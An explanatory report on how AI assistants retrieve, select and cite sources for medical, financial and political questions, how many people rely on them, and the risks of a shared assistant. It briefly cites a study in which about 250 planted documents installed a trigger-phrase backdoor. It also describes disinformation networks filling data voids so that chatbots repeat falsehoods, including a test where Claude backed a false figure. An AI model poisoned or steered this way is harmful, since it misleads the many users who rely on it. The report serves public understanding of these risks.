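# AI assistants as gatekeepers: what is at stake when people rely on them for medical, financial and political questions

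## What happens between a question to an AI assistant and its answer?

An AI assistant is a chatbot or search feature that answers questions in its own words, often after searching the web. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Perplexity all work this way. Google also puts an AI-written answer, called an AI Overview, above the ordinary results of many searches. Much of what people ask is trivial, but some questions are consequential, meaning the answer may change what a person does about health, money or a vote.

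A person might ask an AI assistant, "Is this supplement safe with my blood pressure pills?", read a one-paragraph answer, and then decide whether to take the supplement. In the seconds before the answer appears, the software determines whether to look anything up, what to search for, which pages to read, which parts of them to use, and which pages to cite. The person sees only the answer and a few links.

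### What the model has learned and what it looks up

Every assistant runs on a large language model, a program that writes by predicting one word after another from patterns in an enormous body of text. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes the roles involved. Content creators publish the text, mostly on the web. A developer selects from it, trains the model and writes a "pre-prompt", a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first word. A provider, usually the same company, offers the result to the public. Training stops at some date, and the model retains what it took from the text only as numbers, so nobody can look up which page a particular claim came from.

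Retrieval is the step in which an assistant fetches outside documents to use in its answer. The software adds their text to the prompt alongside the question, and the model receives both as input. An answer about a supplement can draw on pharmacology the model learned in training, a web page it just retrieved, or both, and the wording will be much the same in each case.

### One question, step by step

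The software first determines whether to search the web. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a page of instructions for programmers, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information, such as news, prices or products. It answers directly when the request draws on "stable knowledge" such as established facts and basic science. The supplement question could fall into either category, because the answer may depend on a long-known drug interaction or on last month's recall of a contaminated batch, and nothing in the question indicates which one matters.

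How often a model searches before answering can depend heavily on how the request is phrased. *Sources of Truth* (Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), an audit of how AI products answer mental health questions, tested this with 380 requests to one of OpenAI's mid-tier models, with a search tool always available. The model searched in 12.1% of the requests that contained only a question, and in 88.4% of those that added a three-word request for sources. When it didn't search, it still wrote a full answer, averaging over 1,300 characters. These figures come from the model as OpenAI sells it to programmers, and they are a poor guide to the consumer product because OpenAI does not disclose which model serves free ChatGPT users. The consumer product gave no citations in 14.5% of its responses in the audit.

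An assistant can answer some questions correctly without searching the web. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for the capitals of 249 countries and territories. It could have searched the web but never did, and it got every capital right. But when given a trending query about how the boxer Ricky Hatton had died, the same set-up answered that he was alive.

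If the assistant does search, it usually doesn't send the person's own words. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers, and may send narrower ones after the first results come back. Approximate location and saved memories from earlier chats can shape the wording. Google calls its own version "query fan-out". For a question about a lawn full of weeds, it might search at the same time for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and prevention. If the supplement is hawthorn extract and the pill is amlodipine, the queries might be "hawthorn amlodipine interaction" and "hawthorn side effects". The software determines whether a query includes the kidney trouble that the person mentioned in spring. ChatGPT's Sources panel lists links but doesn't show the queries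 that found them.

When a question contains a false premise, an assistant can end up searching for evidence to support it. *Chatbots as a Source of Information?*, a guide from Luxembourg's media regulator ALIA, describes a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The test concerned a fabricated video about Ukrainians killed while crossing the river Tisza to escape military service. When the testers asked neutrally whether up to 450 had died there, Claude rejected the claim. When they asked in which river up to 450 die every month, Claude looked for support and backed the false figure with pages from a Russian disinformation network. Someone who asks how much of a supplement to take, instead of whether to take it, also builds a premise into the question.

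The search engine returns a ranked list of pages, each with a title, an address and usually a snippet, which is a line or two of text from the page. Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, describe the ranking as statistical matching. Engines estimate which page will most likely satisfy the searcher, based on the words on the page and in the links that point to it, what other users searched for and clicked, and where the searcher is. This occasionally produces silly results. In the audit by Nguyen and colleagues, one question about anxiety drugs brought up Wikipedia's article on mayonnaise beside a dozen links to the Mayo Clinic.

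Which serious pages are cited matters more. Medication questions in the same audit drew 33.7% of their citations from commercial health sites, a larger share than any other type of question, and drugs.com and GoodRx were prominent among those sites. Publishers' choices also matter. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, found that AI Overviews were less likely to draw on websites that block Google's AI crawler, even though Google's system could still read them.

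The sources behind an AI answer also differ from those an ordinary search would show. Grossman and colleagues compared the sources behind AI Overviews with the first page of Google results for the same queries and found an average overlap of 18%. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that 29.8% of the domains in AI Overviews were missing from the first page. It's unclear whether the AI's sources are better. Xu's team found them more credible on average than the first-page results, but Grossman's team found that they included fewer government and educational sites. The two teams used different queries and measures, and the credibility score that Xu's team used rates news sites, so it is a weak test for pages about herbal extracts.

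After a search, the assistant may read the full pages or only the snippets. A snippet may include the words "generally safe" but leave out an exception for kidney patients that appears four paragraphs down the page. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), researchers gave a model instructions in the style of a commercial AI search product, which told it not to cite a snippet unless the software had also extracted the page itself. Users of the real products can't see whether a similar rule applies. Newer Claude models can also write and run code that filters the search results before any of the text reaches the model. This saves money and reduces clutter, but it could remove the exception for kidney patients, and nothing in the answer would show that it was missing.

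The links under an answer also don't give a full record of what went into it. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 answers from spring 2025. Perplexity's models visited around ten relevant pages per question and cited three or four. OpenAI's logs showed a nearly perfect match between pages read and pages cited, but the researchers attributed this to OpenAI trimming the logs rather than to better citation. Those models are old by now, but outsiders can still study only the part of the process that a company chooses to disclose.

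The model then writes its answer. Suppose one page reports no known interaction, another advises against the combination, and a third dates from 2011. The answer can report this disagreement or pick a side without mentioning it, and a reader who sees only a confident "yes, generally" can't tell that the pages disagreed. Chance also affects the answer. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated questions after five minutes, the verdict of "yes", "no" or "neither" changed in up to 27% of cases.

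Citations come last. A citation supports a claim if the cited page says what the answer claims it says, and this can be measured. Xu and colleagues used a language model to break some 7,500 AI Overviews from March and April 2026 into 98,020 claims and check each one against the cited pages; human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 sampled verdicts. Of all the claims, 11.0% lacked support. Usually the cited pages didn't address the point, but they directly contradicted 2.7% of claims. About half the queries in the sample concerned sport and only 74 of the overviews concerned health, so 11% isn't the error rate for supplement questions. Support was largely unrelated to source quality, which probably holds for supplement questions too, so better sources alone would not fix the problem. Support is also a much weaker standard than truth, because an answer that accurately repeats the supplement seller's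 own page is fully supported even if the page is wrong.

### Two ways for the answer to go bad

Learned and retrieved knowledge go wrong in different ways and at different speeds. To corrupt what a model has learned, someone has to get text into the training data before the developer collects it, then wait for the next model. A small amount of text may be enough. ALIA cites a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which about 250 documents planted a trigger phrase that set off a chosen behaviour, whatever the size of the model. (Planting a trigger is narrower than teaching a model that an unsafe supplement is safe.) The damage lasts until the developer retrains or patches the model. Learned knowledge can also become wrong without an attacker, as it did in the Hatton answer, because facts change after the model is trained.

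The information an assistant retrieves can change quickly. Golebiewski and boyd give an example from November 2017, when a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, a small Texas town. Almost nobody had searched for the town before, so search engines had little to show. People on Twitter and Reddit set out to link the town and the gunman to "Antifa", and within hours they had influenced the first page of results and a Newsweek headline. Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term "data void" for a subject with so few reliable pages that poor ones fill the search results. Publishing better pages can also fix the problem quickly. A supplement with a brand-new name is presumably a data void from its first day on sale, because only the seller has written about it.

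Assistants that search have the same problem. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* tested four chatbots in April 2025 with prompts based on Kremlin-linked false claims. Only 5% of the 416 responses supported the claim. References to the Pravda network, a set of pro-Russian sites, appeared in 34 responses, almost all of them to narrow prompts about details that mainstream outlets had never covered. The paper treats this as evidence for such gaps in coverage, or data voids, and against "grooming", the deliberate seeding of the web so that chatbots will repeat falsehoods. The test used only 13 prompts, and the two explanations seem less distinct than the title suggests. Someone who deliberately publishes material to fill a void, which is one way outsiders can steer an assistant, is both exploiting the gap and manipulating the chatbot.

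### An old job with a new product

A gatekeeper stands between sources and an audience and decides what gets through, as a newspaper editor does when choosing which stories to run. Search engines took over much of this job, and they were never neutral. Golebiewski and boyd report that fewer than 3% of queries on Bing led anyone to the second page of results. AI assistants should therefore be compared with these earlier gatekeepers, not with people surveying the open web for themselves.

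A search engine returns a list of sources to compare. For the supplement, it might show a hospital, a shop, a forum and a drug regulator, each under its own name, so the searcher can see which result comes from a shop. An assistant returns a finished judgement with fewer sources named. Across roughly 56,000 queries, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, counted an average of 4.3 links per AI answer against 10.3 for Google and Bing. OpenAI's 2024 announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT search*, presented this as relief from "multiple searches and digging through links". The digging is tedious, but it was also how people compared sources. ALIA points out that users now hand over the finding, weighing and ranking of sources along with the summarising, while developers exercise a form of editorial control through choices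 that users mostly can't see. Newspaper readers couldn't see what the editor had left out either, but they all got the same page, so a rival or an expert could criticise it in public. An assistant's answer may differ between users and change from one minute to the next.

People can choose not to use chatbots, but AI Overviews are harder to avoid because Google shows them by default in ordinary search. Google says they reach more than 2 billion people, and Xu and colleagues suspect that many of those people don't realise a machine wrote what they are reading. How often an overview appears depends on the query. Grossman and colleagues got one for 51.5% of a representative set of real searches. Xu's team got one for only 13.7% of trending searches, which are mostly short strings about sport and celebrities, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. For queries beginning with "is", like the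 one about the supplement, the figure was 55.5%. Searchers can remove the overview by adding "-AI" to the query, but only if they know about this option.

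## How many people bring medical, financial and political questions to AI assistants?

About half of American adults now use chatbots, and roughly a quarter use them every day. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) bases these figures on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation. About four in ten adults search for information with chatbots, and 13% get news from them. AI summaries in search results have a bigger audience than chatbots, with six in ten adults reading them and another one in ten unsure whether they had. Surveys that ask only about chatbots therefore miss some of the people who get AI answers.

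It's harder to say how many of these people ask about health, money or politics, because each pollster words the question differently and the companies that hold the chat logs count something else.

### Health

Pollsters have studied health far more than finance or politics. Pew surveyed people about it again in June 2026, as reported in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026). KFF, a health policy research organisation, ran one poll around the start of March (KFF, 2026) and another in May (KFF, 2026). *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) describes a survey by Gallup and West Health, a non-profit that works on the cost of healthcare. The polling company YouGov ran a survey in July. All five surveys had national samples, yet their headline figures range from 8% to 34%.

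| Survey | Fieldwork | US adults asked | Who counts as a user | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raynes and Maese | Oct–Dec 2025 | 5,660 | Has used AI for health information or advice | 25% |
| KFF, March poll | Feb–Mar 2026 | 1,343 | Used it for physical or mental health in the past year | 32% |
| KFF, May poll | May 2026 | 2,480 | Uses it for health at least monthly | 29% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | June 2026 | 3,488 | Ever uses a chatbot for any of eight health reasons | 34% |
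| YouGov | July 2026 | 2,494 | Turned to AI first, in the past three months | 8% |

Most of this spread comes from differences in what the surveys asked. YouGov asked where people had turned first, so its 8% leaves out anyone who started with a search engine (24%) or a healthcare professional (22%) and asked ChatGPT later. Kikuchi and colleagues counted anyone who ticked at least one of eight reasons, from understanding lab results to getting information cheaply. That count includes people who wouldn't describe what they do as seeking medical advice. In Pew's own February survey, where medical advice was one item in a general list of uses, a quarter of adults or fewer chose it. Use is clearly rising (KFF's monthly figure was 17% in June 2024), so four months of growth may explain some of the difference. Together, the surveys suggest that about a third of American adults sometimes ask AI about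 their health, and that most of them do so fairly regularly.

A quarter of all adults use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, and 22% use them to learn about treatments, according to Kikuchi and colleagues. Questions like the one about the supplement and the blood pressure pills are also common. In the Gallup survey, 46% of people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days had asked about medication side effects. Of all these recent users, 61% reported using general assistants such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and 55% reported using AI tools inside web searches, such as Google's summaries. In the Pew survey, 44% of adults under 30 used chatbots for health, compared with 17% of those aged 65 and over.

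OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports a much higher figure from the company's own survey, in which three in five American adults said they had used AI for their health or healthcare in the past three months. "Healthcare" here includes insurance claims and medical bills as well as symptoms. Even so, the figure is nearly double what KFF found for a whole year, and the independent polls are safer to rely on.

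### Money and politics

Two large surveys from spring 2026 agree fairly closely on how many people use AI for help with money. In April the polling company Yonder questioned 5,026 people for Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). All of them had a bank account, as nearly every adult in Britain does. According to the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, 16% currently used an AI tool to help with, or do, at least one of six money tasks, such as budgeting, reviewing a pension or managing debt.

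Gallup asked Americans a different question, in a survey with the financial services firm Edward Jones. Kemp, in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, reports that 18% of those who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI tools for it. A quarter of adults hadn't sought any, so the share of all adults is only 13% or 14%. The text of Morga's (2026) Associated Press story, *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice*, correctly limits the figure to people who had sought guidance, but the headline doesn't. Gallup surveyed 5,075 adults aged 21 and over from a panel it recruits at random. That method is sounder than Yonder's, which filled quotas from an online panel whose members may be more comfortable with technology than most people.

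Lloyds Banking Group found much higher use in Britain. FF News' *Brits Bank on Tech* reported in March 2026 that 56% of UK adults had used AI in the past 12 months to help manage their money, three and a half times the FCA's figure. Lloyds covered a full year rather than current use, and "managing money" is broader than the FCA's list of tasks, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a 40-point gap. The FCA survey found that 67% of people used AI for any purpose, so if both surveys were right, about five in six British AI users would have used it for money. The FCA and Gallup figures look more believable, partly because they roughly match each other.

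Use is higher among people with a hard decision to make. In the FCA survey, nearly half of the small group who had sought debt advice in the past year used AI for it, as did around a third of those dealing with pensions or investments. Surveys of narrower groups can find even higher use. The FCA questioned 666 people aged 18 to 40 in July 2026 for *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*. FStech's *Young investors trust AI despite gaps in regulatory understanding, warns FCA* reports that four in five of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing. That figure may well be accurate for young investors, but it can't be applied to the general public.

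The most useful poll on politics is by Change Research, which in May 2026 asked 1,892 registered American voters which sources they were likely to use to learn about that year's candidates. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports that 15% were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot, while 58% were very unlikely to. News articles came first at 68%, and 62% expected to use Google Search. Change Research found its respondents through online adverts and text messages, which is a weaker method than a random panel, and people are not always good at predicting what they will do in six months. But the 15% is close to the 13% in Pew's survey who get news from chatbots, so it's probably roughly right.

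The 62% for Google Search could matter more than the 15%, because a voter who searches for a candidate may get an AI Overview without asking for one. The poll didn't measure how often that happens.

caucusai argues that the 15% could decide a close race. Arithmetically it could, but only 9% of the voters who were undecided about Congress expected to ask a chatbot, compared with 15% of those backing Democrats and 17% of those backing Republicans. (The undecided expected to use less of everything else as well.) Younger voters were keener, at 21% of those under 35 against 8% of those over 65.

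### What the companies' own logs add

Surveys depend on people's memory and honesty. Chat logs avoid that problem, but the company decides what to count and what to publish.

In January 2026 OpenAI reported that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages worldwide were about healthcare. One in four of its more than 800 million regular users, or over 200 million people, sent such a message in a given week, and more than 40 million did so each day. Nobody outside OpenAI can produce comparable figures. They are hard to compare with the surveys because they cover the whole world, one person with a chronic illness can send dozens of messages, and the category is broad. It includes up to 1.9 million messages a week about American health insurance, including bills and claims. OpenAI also published the figures in a document asking the US government to change how it regulates medical AI, so it had a reason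 to want them to be large.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a much narrower definition. The company sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. It then used a model to pick out those in which people asked what they should do in their own personal lives, which left about 38,000, or 6%. Health and wellness made up 27% of these and personal finance 11%, so people sought personal guidance on health in around 1.6% of the 639,000 conversations and on money in around 0.6%.

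The 5% for ChatGPT and the 1.6% for Claude measure different things, so they don't show that ChatGPT's users worry about their health three times as much as Claude's. OpenAI counted messages on a topic, while Anthropic counted conversations that sought a decision and excluded requests for objective information. "What are the side effects of hawthorn?" would count only in OpenAI's figure, while "Should I take hawthorn?" would count in both. Anthropic's definition is closer to a consequential question, but it's too strict, since someone who asks only about side effects may stop taking the pills because of the answer.

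Anthropic's nine categories covered 98% of the guidance conversations, and none was specifically for politics, so few people seem to ask Claude outright how to vote. But the definition of guidance would have excluded anyone who asked only what a candidate's tax plan contains, and most political questions probably begin that way. Claude's users are also an unusual group. At most about one in ten American adults use Claude, while 44% use ChatGPT, according to Gottfried and colleagues.

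### How many people act on the answer?

The evidence so far is about people asking AI assistants questions. There is less evidence that they act on the answers, and nearly all of it is self-reported.

About one American adult in six or seven has used AI to help decide whether to see a doctor, according to two surveys. The figure was 15% in Kikuchi et al. and 16% in KFF's March poll, which covered physical health in the past year. These figures don't show whether the AI recommended seeing a doctor or whether people followed its advice.

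More often, people use AI alongside a doctor. In the Gallup and West Health survey, 59% of recent users said they used it because they like to research on their own before a visit, and 56% because they like to do so afterwards. The pollsters also asked whether something people learned from AI had kept them from seeing a provider they "otherwise would have seen" (West Health-Gallup, *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*). Fourteen percent said yes, which Raynes and Maese project to 14 million adults.

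The projection of 14 million doesn't match the survey's headline figure. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) equates the 25% of adults who have used AI for health with about 66 million people, and 14% of 66 million is only about 9 million. A figure of 14 million would require about 100 million recent users, or nearly four in ten adults. The published base for the question is 2,407 respondents, about 43% of the full sample, so apparently many more people reported using AI for health in the detailed questions about the past month than in the general one. The data support only a rough estimate of 9 to 14 million.

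Even that depends on people's guesses about what they would otherwise have done. Some of the skipped visits were surely unnecessary, since a person who stays home after reading that a cold will clear up by itself has lost nothing. KFF asked more simply whether people saw a professional after consulting AI. Of those who had asked about physical health, 58% did, compared with 42% of those who had asked about mental health. Among all adults under 30, 21% had asked AI about their physical health and then not followed up with a doctor, about twice the share of older adults.

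Trust is a poor guide to how much people rely on AI for health questions. In the Gallup and West Health survey, a third of recent users trusted AI health information and 4% trusted it strongly, yet 14% skipped a medical visit because of it. KFF found that 69% of those who had used AI for physical health trusted it a great deal or a fair amount. Gallup let people answer that they neither trusted nor distrusted it, and a third did, which probably explains much of the difference.

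The FCA survey asked people who had used AI to choose a financial product what they did next. Most, between 62% and 80% depending on the product, said they compared its suggestion with information from other sources. Between 14% (for car insurance) and 25% (for credit cards) said they followed the suggestion, and hardly anyone ignored it. People could give more than one answer, so these groups overlap, and someone who compared three credit cards and then took the one the AI had suggested might have ticked only the box for comparing. Each percentage is rough because only 630 people answered, spread over all the products. These figures also don't show how well people checked or whether they could spot a wrong answer.

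The FCA is more concerned about a smaller group. In *The Mills Review*, a wider study of AI in consumer finance, it classed 7% of adults as "over reliant", meaning they have little confidence in their own ability to use AI but trust it not to mislead them, or to admit when it doesn't know something. When asked what they could do if investment advice from a general chatbot went wrong, 41% of those who use AI for personal finance chose a formal complaints route that doesn't exist, compared with 21% of all adults. In the survey of young investors, according to the law firm Katten, 38% thought it acceptable to invest on the basis of AI output alone, though that doesn't mean they do so.

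The British charity Citizens Advice says in its *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* that its own data shows more people using and trusting chatbots for financial advice, and that its advisers have had trouble with clients who don't believe them. This evidence is anecdotal, but no survey would have captured it.

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, a Stanford study by Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), analysed 249,834 conversations from Claude's consumer website in April and May 2026, using data from Anthropic. A model sorted the tasks into four tiers according to how reversible they were, who would see the result and how much damage an error could do. About a third of conversations had no task to assess. Of the rest, 56% fell into the top two tiers, "consequential" and "high stakes", which is a little over a third of all conversations.

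Legal and financial guidance scored highest of nine fields, with about 24% of its conversations in the high-stakes tier. Personal health and lifestyle scored second lowest. The scale gives weight to outside visibility and effects on other people, so a contract scores high. A private decision about pills can score low and still put the person who takes them in hospital, so the low score for health is a poor measure of how dangerous a wrong answer could be.

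Shao and colleagues also found that people kept a good deal of control. In 72% of conversations, the human led and the AI assisted. People used the output unchanged in 21% of the conversations in the lowest tier but in only 13% of the high-stakes ones, which also ran nearly twice as long. This is mildly reassuring about contracts and business plans, where people have a draft to rework, but less so about advice. Someone can lead the conversation, ask sharp questions about the supplement, and then take it because the answers sounded right. The classification is also less reliable than the sample size suggests. In a first trial with ten conversations for each measure, the model's labels matched the researchers' only 56% of the time, and the researchers reached 100% by refining the instructions against those same conversations.

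Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from its transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or what people did next. It cites a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which found that people are very likely to follow AI guidance even when the stakes are high.

### People with no affordable alternative

Higher-income Americans are more likely to use chatbots for health. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 48% of upper-income adults did so, compared with 28% of lower-income adults. The typical user therefore has access to healthcare. But people's reasons for asking differ by income. In the Gallup and West Health survey, 32% of people in households earning under $24,000 a year said they had used AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those in households earning $180,000 or more.

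KFF's March poll found a similar pattern. Among people who had used AI for health, 19% called the cost of seeing a provider a major reason, as did 32% of those with incomes below $40,000. If roughly three in ten low-income adults use AI for health, about one in ten low-income adults does so largely because a doctor costs too much. This estimate is crude because the surveys draw their income bands differently.

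Obstacles other than money also lead people to ask AI about their health. In the same KFF poll, 38% of users under 30 said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Among West Health's recent users, 42% wanted help outside business hours, 21% had felt dismissed by a provider, and 18% were too embarrassed to talk to a person. OpenAI reports that seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT in the United States take place outside 8am to 5pm, which is only slightly more than those hours' share of the day (15 of 24). A more telling figure is the about 580,000 health messages a week that OpenAI counted from places more than half an hour's drive from a general hospital.

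Professional help with money is even scarcer. Only 9% of people in Britain receive financial advice in a given year, according to the FCA. In the American survey, Kemp divided people by whether their finances supported the life they wanted. Among those under financial stress who had looked for guidance, 14% had worked with a professional adviser and 21% had used AI. Among the financially "fulfilled", 60% had worked with an adviser and 15% had used AI. Family was the most common of these sources for the stressed group, at 43%, so people may often be using chatbots in place of relatives rather than advisers.

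Anthropic found users telling Claude that they had come because they couldn't get or afford a professional. Their questions ranged from medication doses to credit card debt. These users can't easily get a professional's second opinion on an answer. Claude usually responds to such high-stakes questions by acknowledging its limits and recommending human guidance, which these users had said they couldn't get.

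## Why does a bad source matter more when millions share one assistant?

An AI assistant could be more accurate than any doctor, bank clerk or newspaper and still do more damage when it goes wrong, because so many people rely on the same one. Its mistakes reach everyone who gets the same answer, its larger audience gives people more reason to corrupt it, and its users have fewer chances to see a page that disagrees when they get a single answer. Some of these reasons are stronger than others, and researchers disagree about whether assistants narrow the range of sources.

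### One mistake, a million times over

"Algorithmic monoculture" means using a single system for all decisions of a certain kind. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest if every field has the same crop. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI forecasting, traces the concern to a 2021 paper by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. If every institution uses the same model, they all make the same errors, and having many decision-makers no longer helps.

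Suppose a million people ask whether a supplement is safe, and any adviser has a 1% chance of wrongly saying yes. If each person has a separate adviser, and the advisers make errors independently, they mislead 10,000 people on average. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from that average, is √(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 100, so the total will almost always fall between 9,700 and 10,300.

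Now suppose that all million people share one adviser that tells everyone the same thing. There is a 99% chance that it misleads nobody and a 1% chance that it misleads everyone. The average number misled is still 10,000, but the standard deviation is 1,000,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 99,500.

How much it matters that many people get the same bad advice at once depends on the harm. If one person's illness doesn't make the next person's worse, a shared assistant is about as bad as many separate sources with the same average error rate. But hospitals can handle a few poisonings at a time more easily than a million in one week, and a bank can survive scattered withdrawals but not a run. The spread of errors also matters in elections, because independent mistakes about the candidates partly cancel out, while a shared mistake pushes everyone the same way.

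Real advisers fall between these extremes. Doctors learn from the same textbooks, and an assistant doesn't give everyone the same answer (Kirsten and colleagues saw verdicts change within five minutes). If ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, the standard deviation becomes √(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 × [1 + 999,999ρ]). A correlation of 0.01 raises it from 100 to about 9,950, so a profession with even a small common blind spot is far from the independent advisers in the example. A correlation of 0.25 gives about 49,750, half the fully shared figure, so some variation between answers reduces the spread less than one might expect.

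Asking a second assistant offers limited protection, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this was especially true of larger models and models from the same company, and concludes that using several is "not a panacea". *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that some shared error is normal, because many models get hard questions wrong, so the amount of monoculture researchers find depends on how much agreement they expected. That matters for deciding whether the companies' methods are too alike, but for someone checking an answer, it means a second assistant helps least on the hardest questions.

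Different assistants usually cite different pages. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) compared the pages that ChatGPT, Google, Perplexity and Copilot cited for the same prompts. The average overlap between two assistants was under 3% even for the prompt where they agreed most. But *Navigating the Shift* (2026), which tested consumer questions such as requests for the best-reviewed airlines, found that AI engines relied on a concentrated set of shared sources for niche subjects. A bad page may therefore affect only one assistant if its subject is well covered, but several if it is about an obscure supplement.

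### A bigger prize for cheating

The example assumed a fixed 1% chance of error, which is reasonable for accidental errors but not when someone is trying to cause them. Getting a page into an assistant's answer takes roughly the same work whether a thousand people or a million will read it, so the reward for that work grows with the audience.

Suppose a seller earns $20 a bottle and one reader in a thousand buys after seeing the assistant recommend the product. A thousand readers are worth $20 and a million are worth $20,000, so a $5,000 campaign to get that recommendation is profitable only with the larger audience. If such campaigns raise the chance of a wrong answer from 1% to 3%, the average number of people misled in the earlier example triples to 30,000. The second step is therefore more worrying than the first, because it raises the average as well as the spread.

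Google says over 2.5 billion people use AI Overviews each month and over a billion use AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, according to InternetUA's *Британія першою надала видавцям право вийти з ШІ-пошуку Google* (2026).

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that a single target always leads to more cheating. They discuss a model in which cheating greatly raises a candidate's score on one test, while real improvement raises scores modestly on every test. Cheating is most worthwhile when there is only one test. But someone who faces many tests can still choose one to cheat on, and a single system can make cheating harder by averaging many tests into one score.

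An assistant that compared a dozen independent sources would have some of this protection, because corrupting one source would barely change its answer, but one that repeats the only page it found would have none. A larger audience increases the reward for cheating, but it can also increase the money available for defence, since a company with a billion users can spend more than a small health website can.

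### Fewer pages to compare

Zhang and colleagues counted about four links per AI answer and ten per page of search results. They also found that 82% of Grok's responses and 38% of Gemini's cited no website.

Suppose each link has a 20% chance of leading to a page with the warning a reader needs. A reader who opens ten links has an 89% chance of reaching at least one such page, and a reader who opens four has a 59% chance. These figures assume that the pages don't copy each other, and few people open every link. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

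This part of the argument has weakened as the products have changed. Zhang's team collected its data in summer 2025. In a June snapshot for *Scoring With the Engine*, ChatGPT cited an average of 17.8 pages per prompt and Google 12.1, though Copilot cited only 4.5. Xu's team counted a median of eight references per AI Overview, and 11 for health queries. Readers who want alternatives can now often find about as many as on a page of search results, but they have less reason to look because the assistant has already chosen between them.

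### How concentrated are the sources?

Source concentration is the extent to which an assistant's citations or referrals go to a few sites. *LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026) measured it using estimates of monthly visits from SEMrush, a company that sells web traffic data. The estimates cover 8,082 news and media sites from January 2022 to December 2025 and allow visits from ordinary search to be compared with visits from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini, Claude and Grok.

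They used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists also use to judge whether a few companies dominate a market. To calculate it, they squared each site's share of the visits, added up the squares and multiplied by 10,000. If one site gets every visit, the index is 10,000. If two sites get half each, it is (0.25 + 0.25) × 10,000, or 5,000. Squaring gives big sites extra weight, so thousands of tiny ones hardly affect the result.

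In 2025 the index was 57 for ordinary search and ranged from 166 (Grok) to 475 (Perplexity) for the AI platforms. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equally popular sites that would produce the same figure, which is about 175 for search, 60 for Grok and 21 for Perplexity. Perplexity's index rose from about 260 when it entered the data to about 590 at the end of 2025, equivalent to a drop from about 38 sites to 17.

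These differences are large, but even 590 is low by the standards of American merger guidelines, which class a market as highly concentrated only above 1,800. Perplexity also sends people to far more than 17 sites, though most get very little traffic.

The bigger difficulty is that the index is based on clicks. A page can shape an answer that a million people read even if none of them opens it, and traffic data doesn't capture that influence. Studies that count the links in the answers give different results. Xu and colleagues found that the five most common sites received 20.0% of the links in AI Overviews, compared with 47.0% of the links on the first page of results. Zhang's team also found that AI engines spread their links more evenly than Google and Bing. Both findings are compatible with the traffic data if assistants link to a wide range of sites but people click on the few they know,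 though nobody seems to have tested this.

How concentrated citations are also depends heavily on the product. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the 25 most cited domains took 15.6% of Copilot's citations and 31.6% of Perplexity's. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), which included Chinese assistants, found a wider range, with the top 20 domains taking 20.5% of DeepSeek's citations and 70.8% of those from Baidu's assistant, Wenxin. Nearly a quarter of Wenxin's citations went to sites that Baidu owns, 13.7 times the share those sites got on other platforms. That looks more like a business decision than something that has to happen when AI answers questions.

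### Are they better or worse sources?

If an assistant sends everyone to the same few sites, the reliability of those sites matters a great deal. Zhou and colleagues used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that scores news publishers for factual reliability from 0 (best) to 10 (worst). Weighted by visits, the sites people reached through ordinary search averaged 2.50, while those they reached through AI platforms averaged between 1.68 and 2.18, so people who clicked through from an assistant reached more reliable sites on average. Academic journals received 10–16% of visits from the AI platforms and 1.7% of visits from search. Among the AI platforms, Perplexity sent people to the most reliable sites and had the most concentrated visits, while Grok came last on reliability and spread its visits most widely.

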